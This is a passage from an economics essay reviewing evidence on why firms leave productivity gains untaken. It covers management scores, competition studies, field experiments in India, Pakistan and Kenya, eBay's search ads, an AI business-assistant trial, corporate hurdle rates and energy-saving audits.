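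Another group of studies estimates a "frontier," the most that any firm could produce from given inputs, and scores each firm by how close it comes. Frantz (2018), in *Harvey Leibenstein, and an anomaly called X-Efficiency*, puts the average score at 0.8, meaning a typical firm produces 80 percent of what the frontier allows. The scores depend heavily on the period, sample and method, and those he reports for Chinese banks range from 0.35 to 0.97. The average score of Spanish banks rose from 0.53 to 0.79 between 1985 and 1995, while the government was removing restrictions on competition. Weaker banks may have improved, but the average could also have risen because some of them closed or merged.

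None of these figures shows whether firms miss many small gains or a few large ones. A plant could close a gap of 92 percent with one change that almost doubled its output, or with about 66 improvements of 1 percent each.

### What management scores add

For a study published in 2007, Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen had interviewers telephone managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. The interviewers asked about 18 management practices, such as how a factory tracked its output, what it did after a breakdown and whether it promoted people for good work, and scored each practice from 1 to 5. The managers didn't know that anyone was scoring them, and the interviewers didn't know how profitable the firms were.

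Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. Moving from the bottom to the top quarter of scores was associated with roughly 3 to 7.5 percent higher productivity. Many of the practices are individually modest, so the scores measure small gains more closely than a comparison of total output does. Low scores were more common where competition was weak and at family firms that had passed control to the eldest son.

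A correlation can't show that better practices raised productivity, since a successful firm may have more money to spend on good managers. A later field experiment with Indian textile firms tested this directly. When Bloom and Van Reenen asked managers in a larger set of interviews to rate their own firms, the average answer was about 7 out of 10, and the ratings had almost no connection with how well the firms performed. This weakens another argument Stigler could make, that each firm had chosen the practices that suited it, because a manager who doesn't know that his firm is badly run hasn't weighed the costs of improving it.

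In a later survey with the US Census Bureau, Bloom and colleagues found that about 40 percent of the variation in management practices was between plants of the same company. Some of those plants may have needed different methods, but a company that already uses a good practice at one plant knows at least something about it, and the plants all have the same owners.

### Three ways competition can raise productivity

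Plants in more competitive markets are often more productive, but competition can bring this about in several ways.

| Effect of competition | What happens | What a researcher would see |
|---|---|---|
| It removes weak firms | Customers leave high-cost plants, which shrink or close | Average productivity rises even if no surviving plant improves |
| It makes managers try harder | Managers look for savings they had ignored | Surviving plants improve as managers change methods within their control |
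| It shrinks the slack that can be shared out | Owners, managers and workers have less surplus to divide | Surviving plants improve as staffing, pay or work rules change |

The last effect can occur even when managers have always wanted the saving. Suppose a mine sells ore for $50 a ton and spends $40 to produce it. Different work rules would cut the cost to $25 but eliminate jobs, and the union would strike to block the change, so the owners settle for a profit of $10 a ton. Then a foreign producer offers ore at $35. Under the old rules the mine would lose $5 a ton and close, so the union accepts the new ones. Productivity jumps, but the owners still earn $10 a ton because the $15 saving goes to customers through the lower price.

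Before the rival arrived, the owners could have offered to share the saving of $15 a ton with the workers. If the workers valued the old rules at more than that, no deal could have made both sides better off, and Stigler's description fits. If they valued the rules at less, such a deal was possible, but something prevented it. The workers may have doubted that the owners would keep their promises, or the owners may have feared that one concession would lead to demands for others.

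### Concrete plants

Ready-mix concrete is useful for separating these effects because it is sold in separate local markets, some with many more plants than others. The markets are local because concrete hardens within hours, so trucks can't carry it far. The product is also fairly uniform, which reduces the problem of measuring output by revenue. Syverson found in 2004 that concrete plants in dense markets were more productive on average and differed less in productivity. He attributed this to selection, since high-cost plants have trouble surviving where customers can easily switch.

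Matthew Backus tested that explanation in *Why Is Productivity Correlated with Competition?* (2020). If competition raises productivity by moving customers to more productive plants, those plants should have an especially large share of sales in competitive markets. Backus found no evidence that they do. He then modeled which plants close, to correct for the fact that researchers see only the survivors, and the link between competition and productivity remained.

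He also compared the full range of plant productivity across markets. Selection, which removes the worst plants, should raise the bottom of the range much more than the top, whereas a direct effect on existing plants can raise both. The pattern he found did not fit selection. All three tests indicated that plants become more productive when they face more competition.

Less productive plants close more often than more productive ones, a result that Syverson's survey calls robust across countries and periods. But Backus found that they weren't noticeably more likely to close in more competitive concrete markets. This agrees with models of selection, which predict that weaker firms are driven out slowly when differences in profit are small.

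Backus's results don't establish that managers tried harder. He mentions both better management and specialization as possible explanations. A plant with many neighbors may do well to concentrate on one type of job, which would raise its output even if its managers hadn't overlooked any gains before.

### Iron ore after the Brazilians arrived

Iron ore mines around the Great Lakes faced no foreign competition in their local steel market for almost a century. In the early 1980s, demand for steel collapsed, and Brazilian producers offered to deliver ore to Chicago for much less than the local price. *What Determines Productivity?* (Schmitz 2005) examines how the American and Canadian mines responded.

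Output per hour of work doubled within a few years, after barely changing in the previous decade. The mines also got over 50 percent more ore from the same amount of materials, and more from their equipment. An increase this large is striking during a slump, when output per worker normally falls because a mine still needs many of its staff even if it produces less.

Schmitz concluded that most of the gain came from changes in work practices and little from the closing of weak mines. Union contracts had divided repair work among many job categories, so an operator whose machine broke down often had to wait for the right kind of repair worker, even for a simple fault. New contracts combined jobs and let operators do minor repairs. The mines then needed fewer repair workers, and their machines spent more time running, which also raised the output from capital and materials.

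Schmitz and Galdon-Sanchez, in *Competitive Pressure and Labor Productivity*, compared iron ore mines in the Atlantic and Pacific to check whether competition, rather than new technology, explained productivity gains. Steel production fell by about a third around the Atlantic but very little around the Pacific. Because ore is expensive to ship relative to its value, Atlantic mines faced a much greater competitive threat. Most Atlantic producers doubled their output per worker, while Pacific producers improved little. A new mining technology available everywhere would not have produced this pattern.

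The mines had left a very large gain untaken for years. If labor made up a third of a mine's costs, doubling output per worker would cut total costs by about 17 percent. But the owners couldn't take the gain alone. *Mining Surplus* (Greenwood and Weiss, 2013) notes that companies and unions had been dividing the industry's surplus, and models how greater competition raises productivity under such an arrangement. The old rules gave union members more jobs and easier work, so part of the apparent waste in the productivity figures was income to them in another form. Schmitz's evidence shows that an organization can leave a large gain untaken when some of its members can block it. It is weaker evidence that the people who wanted profit weren't looking for such gains.

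Cyert and March's theory also predicts a sudden search for savings when a company's survival is threatened. The history of contract talks could help separate the two explanations. If managers asked for flexible rules year after year and the union refused, slack-sharing is the better explanation. If they first asked when the Brazilian ore arrived, they had probably been satisficing.

### Managers protected from takeover

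A manager can face less pressure even when the firm's customers and rivals stay the same, for example when a hostile takeover becomes less likely. In a hostile takeover, an outsider buys a badly run company against its managers' wishes and usually replaces them. In the 1980s, many American states passed laws that made such takeovers harder. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used these laws in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003) to study what managers do when they feel safer.

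The laws applied to companies incorporated in a state, wherever their factories were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare two plants in the same state and industry, only one of which was owned by a company that a new law protected. Because both plants faced the same local economy, a regional boom or slump is less likely to have caused any difference between them.

At the protected companies, wages rose, especially for white-collar workers. Managers closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones. Productivity and profitability fell. The managers seem to have used their freedom to avoid difficult choices, such as closing a plant or refusing a pay rise, rather than to build the larger companies many economists had expected.

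The effects were a few percent at most, so this study is closer to a case of small gains than the iron ore study is. It also points to agency conflict more directly than the others do, because the laws changed managers' personal risk without changing what they knew or how hard it was to find savings. Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller (2010) found that the laws reduced operating performance only in industries with weak competition, apparently because managers in more competitive industries had little room to relax.

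There is some doubt about how much difference the laws made. Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry (2018) pointed out that many companies already had their own takeover defenses, and that court decisions affected how much protection each law added. So some managers in the protected group may have been no safer than before.

### Large gains made of small parts

Most of the gains in these studies were large relative to costs, and firms had passed up some of them for decades. Whether firms ignore small gains even more often depends on what kept them from taking the large ones. A mine that needed its union's consent to reorganize repairs could still switch explosives suppliers without it, and its managers may have done so whenever another supplier was 1 percent cheaper. Horndal's steady improvement shows that a plant can keep making small gains without any large change.

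A large gain can depend on many small changes made together, as with the airline's fares. Letting one operator replace one fuse saves a few minutes, but rewriting the rules for everyone allowed the mines to employ fewer repair workers.

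## Field experiments that offer firms an overlooked gain

When the Great Lakes mines doubled their output per worker, economists learned that a large gain had been available, but they had to infer from history why nobody had taken it sooner. A field experiment can directly test both whether a gain is available and why firms haven't taken it. Researchers offer a change to randomly chosen firms and compare them with the rest. If the firms that got the offer earn more after all costs, by more than chance would explain, the gain was real.

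Researchers can also learn what keeps a firm from acting by varying what they offer. With shops like the one that kept its expensive card-payment contract, they could send some a leaflet, offer managers at others a bonus, and compare how many in each group switched. Real offers often address more than one obstacle at once. For example, a consultant who explains a better method and then helps install it both informs the owner and reduces the effort of deciding.

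### Owners who did not know or did not believe

The best-known experiment of this kind began in 2008 with 17 textile firms around Mumbai. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published the results in 2013. The firms averaged about 270 employees and $7.5 million in yearly sales, according to *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of economists who run randomized trials. The firms' storerooms were often disorganized, and 19 percent of factory workers checked and mended faulty cloth.

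An international consulting company spent about 15 days at each plant diagnosing its problems and recommending changes. At 11 randomly chosen firms, the consultants stayed another four months to help introduce 38 standard practices, such as recording every defect by type, reviewing the records daily and maintaining the looms on a schedule. The other six firms got only the diagnosis.

In the plants that got the full treatment, output rose by 9.4 percent and productivity by 16.6 percent within a year. Defects fell by between a third and a half, depending on the calculation. Some plants found yarn they hadn't known they owned. The owners would not show the researchers their accounts, so the researchers used savings on mending, yarn and so on to estimate that yearly profit rose by about $325,000 per plant. Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials of business policy, reports that an ordinary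 client would have paid about $250,000 for the consulting. If both figures are right, the consulting would have paid for itself in about nine months.

The gain was large, but it came from many practices that each added a modest amount. Treated plants adopted about 14 more of the 38 practices, so each new practice was worth roughly $23,000 a year on average, or about half a percent of a plant's sales if the firms' sales were spread evenly over their 28 plants. A single practice might have earned much less alone, since a record of defects is of little use unless staff meet to act on it.

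J-PAL's summary names lack of information as the most important obstacle but calls the evidence speculative. Owners had heard of simple practices, such as measuring defects, but didn't believe these would raise profit. They often hadn't heard of less common practices, such as daily factory meetings. However, the six comparison firms also received a diagnosis and a list of recommendations, and Innovation Growth Lab notes that they typically didn't adopt the more complex practices, so telling an owner about a gain was not enough. The owners may have doubted the advice, or they may have needed the extra months of skilled labor to carry it out.

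Blattman, in *Evidence of $100 bills lying on (Indian) sidewalks*, offers another explanation, which emphasizes agency conflict. Owners trusted only male relatives to run a plant. The new records let them check on other managers daily, so they could safely delegate the work that the improvements required. The most efficient firm in the study had only one plant because its owner had no sons or brothers. The reliance on relatives also helps explain why better-run firms hadn't driven out the others. Market selection requires profitable firms to grow, and these firms stopped growing when they had no more male relatives to run new plants.

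*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) found that nine years after the experiment, the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but still used significantly more of them than the comparison plants did. Many practices had spread to other plants of the same firm, but few to other firms in the study. Innovation Growth Lab puts the later gain in looms per employee at 26.7 percent. That figure is uncertain, because a 2018 version of the follow-up found that neither the rise in looms nor the fall in workers was statistically significant.

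Firms most often said they had lost practices because managers had left or directors had no time. Keeping a practice going for nine years takes time that directors could spend on other work, and an estimate made in the first year can easily leave those hours out. Some of the dropped practices may not have been worth maintaining. Others probably disappeared because only one person at the plant understood them, as may have happened in the factories that abandoned the ILO's methods. Innovation Growth Lab also suggests that small improvements prompted by a diagnosis may be less likely to last than large ones introduced with intensive support.

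### Workers who would lose from the change

Workers in Sialkot, Pakistan, cut soccer ball panels from sheets of artificial leather. In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) describe a die they designed to cut more panels from each sheet. CDEP, a Columbia University research center, explains under the same title that they invented their own technology because economists can usually study how a technology spread only after the fact.

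The die saved about 1 percent of the cost of a ball. If a factory spends $92 making goods it sells for $100, that saving would raise its profit from $8 to $8.92, or by 11.5 percent. The researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms, nearly all of which stood to gain from it, but only a few were using it after 15 months.

Atkin and colleagues suspected that the problem was how the factories paid their workers. Most cutters earned a fixed amount per piece, so they gained nothing by saving leather and lost money while the unfamiliar die slowed them down. A cutter who earned $6 a day and worked 10 percent slower for 25 days would lose $15. Workers could protect their earnings by telling the owner that the die was no good.

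To test this, the researchers returned to firms that already had the die. They randomly selected some of these firms and offered one cutter and one printer at each about a month's earnings for showing the owner that they could use the die competently. Adoption rose significantly. The payment was tiny relative to what the firm stood to save, so the owners could easily have offered it themselves. If they relied mainly on the cutter for information about the die, they may have seen no reason to pay, and agency conflict would have caused their ignorance.

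The test has a weakness, because the bonus also led cutters to demonstrate the die. An owner who watched a cutter use it learned that it worked, and this may have mattered as much as the money. Other explanations had less support. According to J-PAL's *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, adoption had no clear relationship with the ability of workers and managers, the size of the firm, or the quality of its balls.

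Better information can reduce an agency conflict without a bonus. In *Monitoring in small firms*, economists put tracking devices in Kenyan minibuses and let randomly chosen owners see the data. Those owners changed their contracts to encourage drivers to work harder and take fewer risks. The owners' costs fell and their profits rose.

### Losses that nobody was watching

Many Kenyan shops lose sales because they run out of change. A customer offers a 500-shilling note for goods worth 70 shillings, for example, and leaves when the shopkeeper can't break it. Beaman, Magruder and Robinson (2014), in *Minding Small Change among Small Firms in Kenya*, estimated that the average firm lost 5 to 8 percent of its profit this way. Jake Kendall, who worked with Robinson through the Gates Foundation, adds that owners spent about two hours a week looking for change.

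Owners might have had good reasons to keep little change in the till, such as the risk of theft or the need to spend the money on stock. Beaman and colleagues tested these explanations with 508 firms in Busia District, near the Ugandan border. They asked some owners every week about lost sales and, in a separate treatment, told owners how much they were losing.

Both treatments altered how the firms managed their change and reduced lost sales. The weekly questions didn't make theft less likely or free up money for stock, so Beaman and colleagues conclude that neither theft nor a shortage of money was the main obstacle. The questions also contained no advice. J-PAL's *Credit, Change, and Lost Sales* argues that the owners already had the facts about their own lost sales but hadn't been paying attention to them. The second treatment told owners how other firms behaved on average, but the weekly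 questions worked without that information.

Owners reported their own lost sales, and after being asked the same question every week, they may have started giving the answer they thought the researcher wanted. This bias is less likely to explain the changes in how they managed their cash. If the results are sound, these firms missed a gain that took no special skill, needed nobody else's consent and cost very little to collect.

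Satisficing could produce the same behavior. An owner who is earning enough has no reason to count the customers who walk out until a visitor starts asking about them. The experiment didn't compare owners above and below their profit targets, so it can't show whether a bad month would also have led owners to count these customers.

### Figures that measured the wrong thing

eBay misjudged a large expense despite having specialists and detailed click records. It paid search engines to show its ads when people searched for particular words. The ads looked very profitable because people who clicked them often went on to buy something. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, tested how profitable they were by switching ads off.

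They began with searches that included the company's own name. Suppose 100 people search for "eBay," and 60 click the ad while 40 click the free link below it. The company's records would show 60 visits from the ad. But if 99 of the 100 people would have visited without the ad, it added only one visit.

When eBay stopped advertising on its own name on Microsoft's MSN, clicks from MSN fell by only 5.6 percent, Blake and colleagues report in the study's supplement. Even that fall could have been seasonal, so they adjusted for it using clicks from Google, where eBay was still buying the ads, and found that the ads had no measurable short-term benefit.

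Ads on other searches, such as those for a product, did attract new and infrequent customers. But most of the money went on clicks from frequent customers, who would have bought anyway. Suppose eBay paid $1 each for 100 clicks. If 80 came from frequent customers and the other 20 each brought in $2 of extra profit, eBay would have doubled its money on those 20 clicks but spent $100 to earn $40 overall. The average return in the actual experiments was also negative, and far below conventional estimates.

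More effort or more data of the same kind wouldn't have corrected the mistake, because the records couldn't show what customers would have done without the ads. Agency conflict may have contributed, since a marketing team has little to gain from a test that could shrink its budget, but the experiments don't establish this. The researchers worked with eBay, so the company did eventually look for the gain. The result may not apply to less famous businesses, whose customers are less likely to find them without an ad.

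### Whether cheap advice is enough

If ignorance keeps many small firms from improving, inexpensive advice should help them. Nicholas Otis and four colleagues tested this with 640 Kenyan business owners in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They gave 322 owners unlimited WhatsApp access to an assistant built on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. The other 318 received a business guide, which almost none mentioned when they later described changes to their businesses. Coauthor David Holtz told Columbia Business School that the assistant cost only a few dollars. Human training programs usually cost hundreds of dollars per person.

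On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. Average monthly profit in the follow-up surveys was 25,987 shillings for owners with the assistant and 25,699 for the rest. But owners whose businesses had been performing below the median did nearly 10 percent worse with the assistant, while those above it may have done over 15 percent better. The evidence for the benefit is weaker than the evidence for the harm, and falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

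In a 2024 revision, Otis and colleagues found that weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, about two dozen suggestions per owner. A statistical model trained on the questions could not predict which group had sent them. Otis and colleagues had thought in an early draft that the weaker owners asked about harder problems, but they dropped this explanation after analyzing the messages further.

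The groups differed in which suggestions they followed. Among weaker owners, 39 percent of those without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes, and the share was about 12 percentage points higher among those with it. Advice to discount or advertise is easy to follow but can be expensive. If a shop buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100, a 10 percent price cut halves its profit on each item, so it must sell twice as many to earn the same total profit.

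Stronger owners chose suggestions that suited their own businesses. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* describes a car-wash owner who introduced a popular detergent and sold cold sodas to waiting customers, and an internet café owner who rented out gaming accessories. The assistant let owners get ideas with almost no effort, but they still had to work out which would be profitable, and for some that was the larger part of the effort of deciding. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, and one with access to a shop's accounts might warn its owner against a ruinous discount.

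Examples from other companies can also widen a firm's search. In *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning studied 515 fast-growing startups. They showed a random group how other firms had reorganized their work around AI, and those startups found 44 percent more uses for it. The founders already had access to the technology but lacked a sense of where in the business to try it, which the researchers call the mapping problem.

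### Different obstacles, different remedies

| Firms | Gain | What the researchers did | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian textile plants | About $325,000 a year per plant | Gave advice and months of help | Ignorance and disbelief, perhaps distrust of managers |
| Pakistani soccer-ball makers | About 1 percent of costs | Paid two workers to demonstrate the die | Agency conflict |
| Kenyan shops | 5 to 8 percent of profit | Asked about lost sales or reported them | Inattention |
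| eBay | Savings on ads that lost money | Switched the ads off | Poor measurement |
| Kenyan owners with an AI assistant | Different for each business | Offered cheap advice | Difficulty judging the advice |

Each case called for a different remedy. More information about the die would have done little to persuade a cutter who lost money by using it. Giving eBay's marketing staff a bonus for clicks would have made matters worse. The company needed information that it could get only by pausing the ads. The Kenyan shopkeepers already had the facts they needed.

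Decision cost could still explain why firms overlooked these gains, even though removing the obstacle often cost little by comparison. The researchers already knew which gain they were looking for, while a shopkeeper who wonders where the shop is losing money has to consider small change, theft, prices, suppliers, opening hours and much else. If each possibility takes three hours to examine and only one in 50 offers a gain worth having, finding one takes 150 hours on average. The gain should therefore be compared with the cost of the whole search, which none of these experiments measured.

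That argument is weaker for the Sialkot factories, which already had the die and only had to find out whether it worked. It also fits poorly with the lost sales in Busia, which happened in front of the owner.

### Which gains an experiment can find

Most of these firms were small or run by their owners. The Indian firms were among the largest 1 percent of manufacturers in the country, but families still controlled them. A big corporation can pay someone to watch full-time for lost sales or wasted leather. But it also has more layers of employees whose interests may differ from the owners', so it might handle inattention better and agency conflict worse. eBay is the only large corporation among these cases, which isn't enough to tell whether that is true in general.

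The researchers also chose gains that looked large and neglected, rather than savings firms had already made. A shop that runs short of change may still have taken other gains, such as finding the cheapest supplier in town, negotiating its rent and arranging its shelves carefully. The experiments therefore show that firms miss some worthwhile gains, but not what share of all such gains they miss.

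Small gains are especially hard to study this way because profits vary so much between firms. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d in average profit at the usual 5 percent significance level, a simple experiment needs about

15.7 × (s/d)²

firms in each group, where s is the standard deviation of profit. In the follow-up surveys of the AI experiment, Otis and colleagues found that monthly profit among owners without the assistant averaged 25,699 shillings, with a standard deviation of 27,924. Detecting a gain of 1 percent would take about 185,000 owners in each group. With 320 in each group and a single survey, the smallest gain that researchers could reliably detect would be about 24 percent of profit. Surveying owners repeatedly and adjusting for their earlier profits brings that figure down, but nowhere near 1 percent.

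Researchers can get around this by measuring an outcome that the change affects more directly, such as leather used per ball or sales lost because a shop lacked small change. They can then detect a much smaller gain, but they have to calculate its effect on profit instead of observing it. Companies that routinely test changes on millions of website visitors have enough data to detect much smaller effects directly.

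## Investment thresholds, profit targets and slack in surveys and company records

The firms in the field experiments missed gains they hadn't noticed or couldn't judge. Many companies also refuse gains they have already found and measured, because of a rule set in advance. One such rule is the hurdle rate, the minimum expected return a company demands before it approves an investment.

Textbooks advise a company to set its hurdle rate, the minimum return it requires of a project, equal to its cost of capital, the return its investors could earn elsewhere at the same risk. Suppose the cost of capital is 8 percent but the company requires 15 percent. It would then refuse a $1 million project that returns 12 percent, or $120,000 a year, although investors would have been satisfied with $80,000. If the project would have paid back the $1 million plus $120,000 after one year, refusing it costs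 investors about $37,000 in today's money. If it would have paid $120,000 a year forever, it was worth $1.5 million to investors, and refusing it costs them $500,000. The same cutoff can therefore rule out gains that are small relative to the investment as well as gains half its size.

### How high companies set the bar

Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, collected hurdle rates from listed companies' calls with investors. Their team read 74,000 paragraphs from calls between 2002 and 2021 and found hurdle rates for 1,284 companies. In 2014, for example, the software company Intuit put its cost of capital at 9 to 9.5 percent and its hurdle rate at 15 percent.

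On average, companies demanded a return of 15.7 percent and estimated their cost of capital at 8.4 percent. More than half of this gap may arise because many companies leave head-office costs, such as planning and marketing a new store, out of a project's forecast and demand a higher return to cover them. Where Gormsen and Huber could be certain that the forecast included all these costs, the average hurdle rate was 11.5 percent. If the forecast for the 12 percent project in the example left out $40,000 a year of head-office costs, the project would actually return 8 percent, and investors would lose nothing when the company refused it.

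Wood (2026) reports in *Hurdle Rate Mistakes Reconsidered* that the companies that count all these costs had a median gap of 2 percentage points, and that only about a tenth had a gap of more than 4. A typical company in this group thus refuses projects that would earn its investors up to 2 percent a year on the sum invested, a small gain by most standards.

Companies seem to follow the rates they announce. When a company's hurdle rate was 1 percentage point higher, its investment over the next year was lower by 0.8 percent of its capital. Companies with higher hurdle rates also reported higher returns on finished projects, although managers may prefer to mention projects that went well.

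Surveys differ on how many companies set a hurdle rate above their cost of capital. Nearly 80 percent of finance chiefs report doing so, according to Barry, Carlin and colleagues in *Project Development with Delegated Bargaining*. In a survey by the Association for Financial Professionals, a trade body, only 38 percent did (*Calibrate Your Hurdle Rate with the Latest Research on Cost of Capital*, 2026).

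### A rate that hardly moves

If companies set hurdle rates by calculating which projects were worthwhile, those rates should change when the cost of capital does. Gormsen and Huber compared reports by the same company in different years.

| Years between reports | Companies whose hurdle rate had changed | Change in hurdle rate per 1-point change in cost of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 17 percent | None detectable |
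| 3–4 | 33 percent | About 0.25 points |
| 12 or more | About 75 percent | About 0.6 points |

Ignorance of the cost of capital explains little of this delay, because about 70 percent of companies had revised their estimate of it within one to two years. The finance chief of Ball Corporation told investors in 2015 that the company's hurdle rate had been 9 percent "for a long time," even though its cost of capital had fallen below 6 percent. The average gap between hurdle rates and the cost of capital at American companies widened by about 2.5 percentage points between 2002 and 2021, as the cost of capital fell.

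A company can change its hurdle rate without new equipment, but the change may disrupt how it makes decisions. Graham (2022), in *Corporate Finance and Reality*, quotes an executive who called her company's rate "sacred" because it gave mid-level employees a clear and stable standard. Another company kept its rate at 17 percent for decades, then cut it by 4 percentage points in 2015. Graham suggests that managers satisfice, keeping simple rules that have worked well enough. But a maximizer would also wait and then make a big change if changing the rule were disruptive enough, so this pattern fits both explanations.

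Investment plans also respond weakly to interest rates. Sharpe and Suarez (2013), in *Do CFOs Think Investment is Sensitive to Interest Rates?*, analyzed a 2012 survey of more than 500 finance chiefs. Only 8 percent said they would invest more if borrowing costs fell by 1 percentage point, and 68 percent said no fall would lead them to invest more.

Ignoring a single cut in borrowing costs may cost a company almost nothing. Suppose debt supplies 30 percent of its capital and it deducts interest from profits taxed at 25 percent. A 1-point fall in borrowing costs then lowers its cost of capital by 0.3 × 0.75, or about 0.2 points. If its cost of capital falls from 8 to 7.8 percent and it still requires a return of 8 percent, it misses only projects that return between 7.8 and 8 percent. But if possible projects are spread evenly over the range of returns, the loss grows with the square of the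 gap between the required return and the cost of capital, so a gap of 2 points costs 100 times as much as a gap of 0.2. A company that comes close to maximizing profit could therefore ignore one cut, but not necessarily all the cuts over twenty years.

Another survey, *The impact of interest* (2025), found a stronger response when companies considered hypothetical changes in the interest rate on their loans. A 1-point cut raised planned investment by about 6 percent the next year, and a half-point cut had a similar effect. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, because average investment can rise even if many companies do nothing. If one in ten companies of equal size raised its investment by 60 percent and the rest ignored the cut, average investment would rise by 6 percent.

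### Whether a high hurdle rate pays for itself

A company has good reason to refuse a project that returns 12 percent if the project would take up managers who could soon be running a better one. Suppose the company's cost of capital is 8 percent, it has one team that can run a $1 million project, and a project returning 20 percent is likely to come along next year. The team would earn $40,000 a year above the cost of capital on the first project and $120,000 on the second, so the company should keep the team free unless the wait would be too long.

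The evidence for this explanation is fairly good. Jagannathan, Matsa and colleagues matched finance chiefs' survey answers to their companies' accounts in *Why Do Firms Use High Discount Rates?* (2016). According to Kellogg Insight's *Why Do Companies Turn Down Profitable Investments?* (2017), the 127 companies had an average hurdle rate of 15 percent and an average cost of capital of about 8 percent, and the gap was larger at companies that reported a shortage of managers or staff. In a 2017 survey that Graham describes, only one company in five accepted every project that cleared its hurdle rate. About half of the respondents blamed a shortage of management time and expertise.

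A shortage of managers could also explain why hurdle rates don't follow interest rates. A company whose managers are already fully occupied can't take on more projects when borrowing gets cheaper. It is harder to see why the shortage would last for decades, since a company that regularly turned down projects worth $500,000 could afford to recruit and train more managers.

Wood thinks companies are short of money instead. They limit their own borrowing because heavy debt is risky, and shareholders dislike new share issues, so established companies mostly finance growth from their own profits. If a company can raise $10 million and has $15 million worth of projects that would return more than 8 percent, it should fund the best and turn down the rest. The pipeline company Kinder Morgan gave investors this reason for its 15 percent hurdle rate in 2016.

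The evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of money explains high hurdle rates. Gormsen and Huber found larger gaps between hurdle rates and the cost of capital at companies that a standard index classifies as short of finance. Jagannathan and colleagues found that such companies added less to their cost of capital, and that companies with high hurdle rates tended to have plenty of cash and little debt. In *Why Isn't Business Investment More Sensitive to Interest Rates?* (2021), Sharpe and Suarez report that the reason companies gave most often for ignoring interest rates was ample cash. Wood replies in effect that a well-run company plans around its limits and so never looks short of money. That may be true, but a limit that doesn't show up in the accounts could be used to explain any hurdle rate.

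#### Waiting for more information

A company can also gain by postponing a project it cannot undo. Suppose the $1 million project will pay either $200,000 or $40,000 a year forever, with equal probability, so its expected return is 12 percent. Investing now is worth $500,000 on average. If the company waits a year and learns which figure is right, it can invest only in the good case, when the project is worth $1.5 million more than it costs. Waiting is therefore worth about $694,000, which is half of $1.5 million discounted by one year at 8 percent. The company should wait, even though it would expect a profit from investing today.

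Some of the variation between companies fits this reasoning. *The Cross-Section of Hurdle Rates for Capital Budgeting* (Jagannathan, Meier and Tarhan, 2011) found that fast-growing companies demand higher returns even though their capital costs less. Gormsen and Huber found that when risk increased, hurdle rates rose more at companies whose equipment would be hard to sell. But the value of waiting differs from project to project, and most companies apply one rate to all their projects. When waiting a year would reveal nothing new about a routine replacement, a high hurdle rate only delays the gain.

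#### Correcting for optimism

Managers who want approval may exaggerate what their projects will earn. If their forecasts are typically 4 points too high, a project forecast to return 12 percent will return about 8, and the company is right to refuse it. Graham cites research showing that finance chiefs' forecasts for their whole companies are about right on average, though they underestimate how often results will be unusually good or bad. But a manager competing for funds has more reason to exaggerate than a finance chief answering a confidential survey, so this evidence doesn't rule out optimism about individual projects. Gormsen and Huber don't rule it out either, but find they can explain the average hurdle rate without it.

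A higher hurdle rate is also a crude correction for inflated forecasts. It penalizes managers who forecast honestly as much as those who don't, and managers can learn to inflate their forecasts further. Comparing past forecasts with results would show which managers to believe.

#### Refusing in order to bargain

Barry and colleagues argue that a company can benefit from a rule that makes it turn down good projects. The $1 million price of the example project may be negotiable. If suppliers believe the company will never accept less than 15 percent, they may cut the price to $800,000, at which $120,000 a year is a 15 percent return. The perpetual project would then be worth $700,000 to investors instead of $500,000. If the suppliers refuse, the company loses the project. On average, the company gains from the rule if suppliers agree to the lower price more than about 71 percent of the time.

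For the threat to be credible, the company must sometimes carry it out. An observer who saw only one refusal would conclude that the company had ignored a gain, even though the policy as a whole might be the most profitable available. This argument can't justify a high hurdle rate when the company has nobody to bargain with, such as when it considers reorganizing its own warehouse.

#### What managers give as reasons

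When companies explained on calls why their hurdle rates were high or stable, 59 percent said this created value for investors. Gormsen and Huber consider this a mistake and find that the gap grew mainly at companies with strong market power, which can survive such mistakes. Wood objects that these profitable companies may simply be the most productive ones.

Managers may also have reasons that they wouldn't give to investors. Jagannathan and colleagues found that companies demand higher returns from projects with company-specific risks, even though shareholders can spread those risks by owning many companies. A manager can't spread them so easily, because she may lose her job if a project fails. Managers who talk of discipline may be concerned for investors, or they may want a respectable way to avoid blame and extra work. Researchers can confirm from records of accepted projects that companies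 follow a rule, but not why they chose it.

### Energy savings that plants turned down

A rejected project is easier to judge when an independent engineer has estimated its cost and savings. For decades, the US Department of Energy has sent university teams to small and medium-sized factories to recommend ways to save energy. In *Information Programs for Technology Adoption* (2004), Soren Anderson and Richard Newell studied nearly 39,000 recommendations made between 1981 and 2000. The average project cost about $7,400 and saved about $5,600 a year, so it would pay for itself in about 16 months. Plants adopted 53 percent of the projects.

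If an average project lasted ten years, its yearly savings of $5,600 would be worth about $37,600 today at a cost of capital of 8 percent, or about $30,000 more than the project cost. But for a plant with $10 million in yearly sales, $5,600 is less than 0.06 percent of revenue.

Anderson and Newell calculated that the plants acted as if they required a return of 50 to 100 percent a year, so a project had to pay for itself within one to two years. Companies of this size often say they use such a rule. The plants were also about 40 percent more sensitive to a project's cost than to its yearly savings. A simple payback rule would weigh the two equally, since doubling the savings shortens the payback period as much as halving the cost. Managers may have trusted the price of a new compressor more than a forecast of what it would save, or the plants may have been short of cash.

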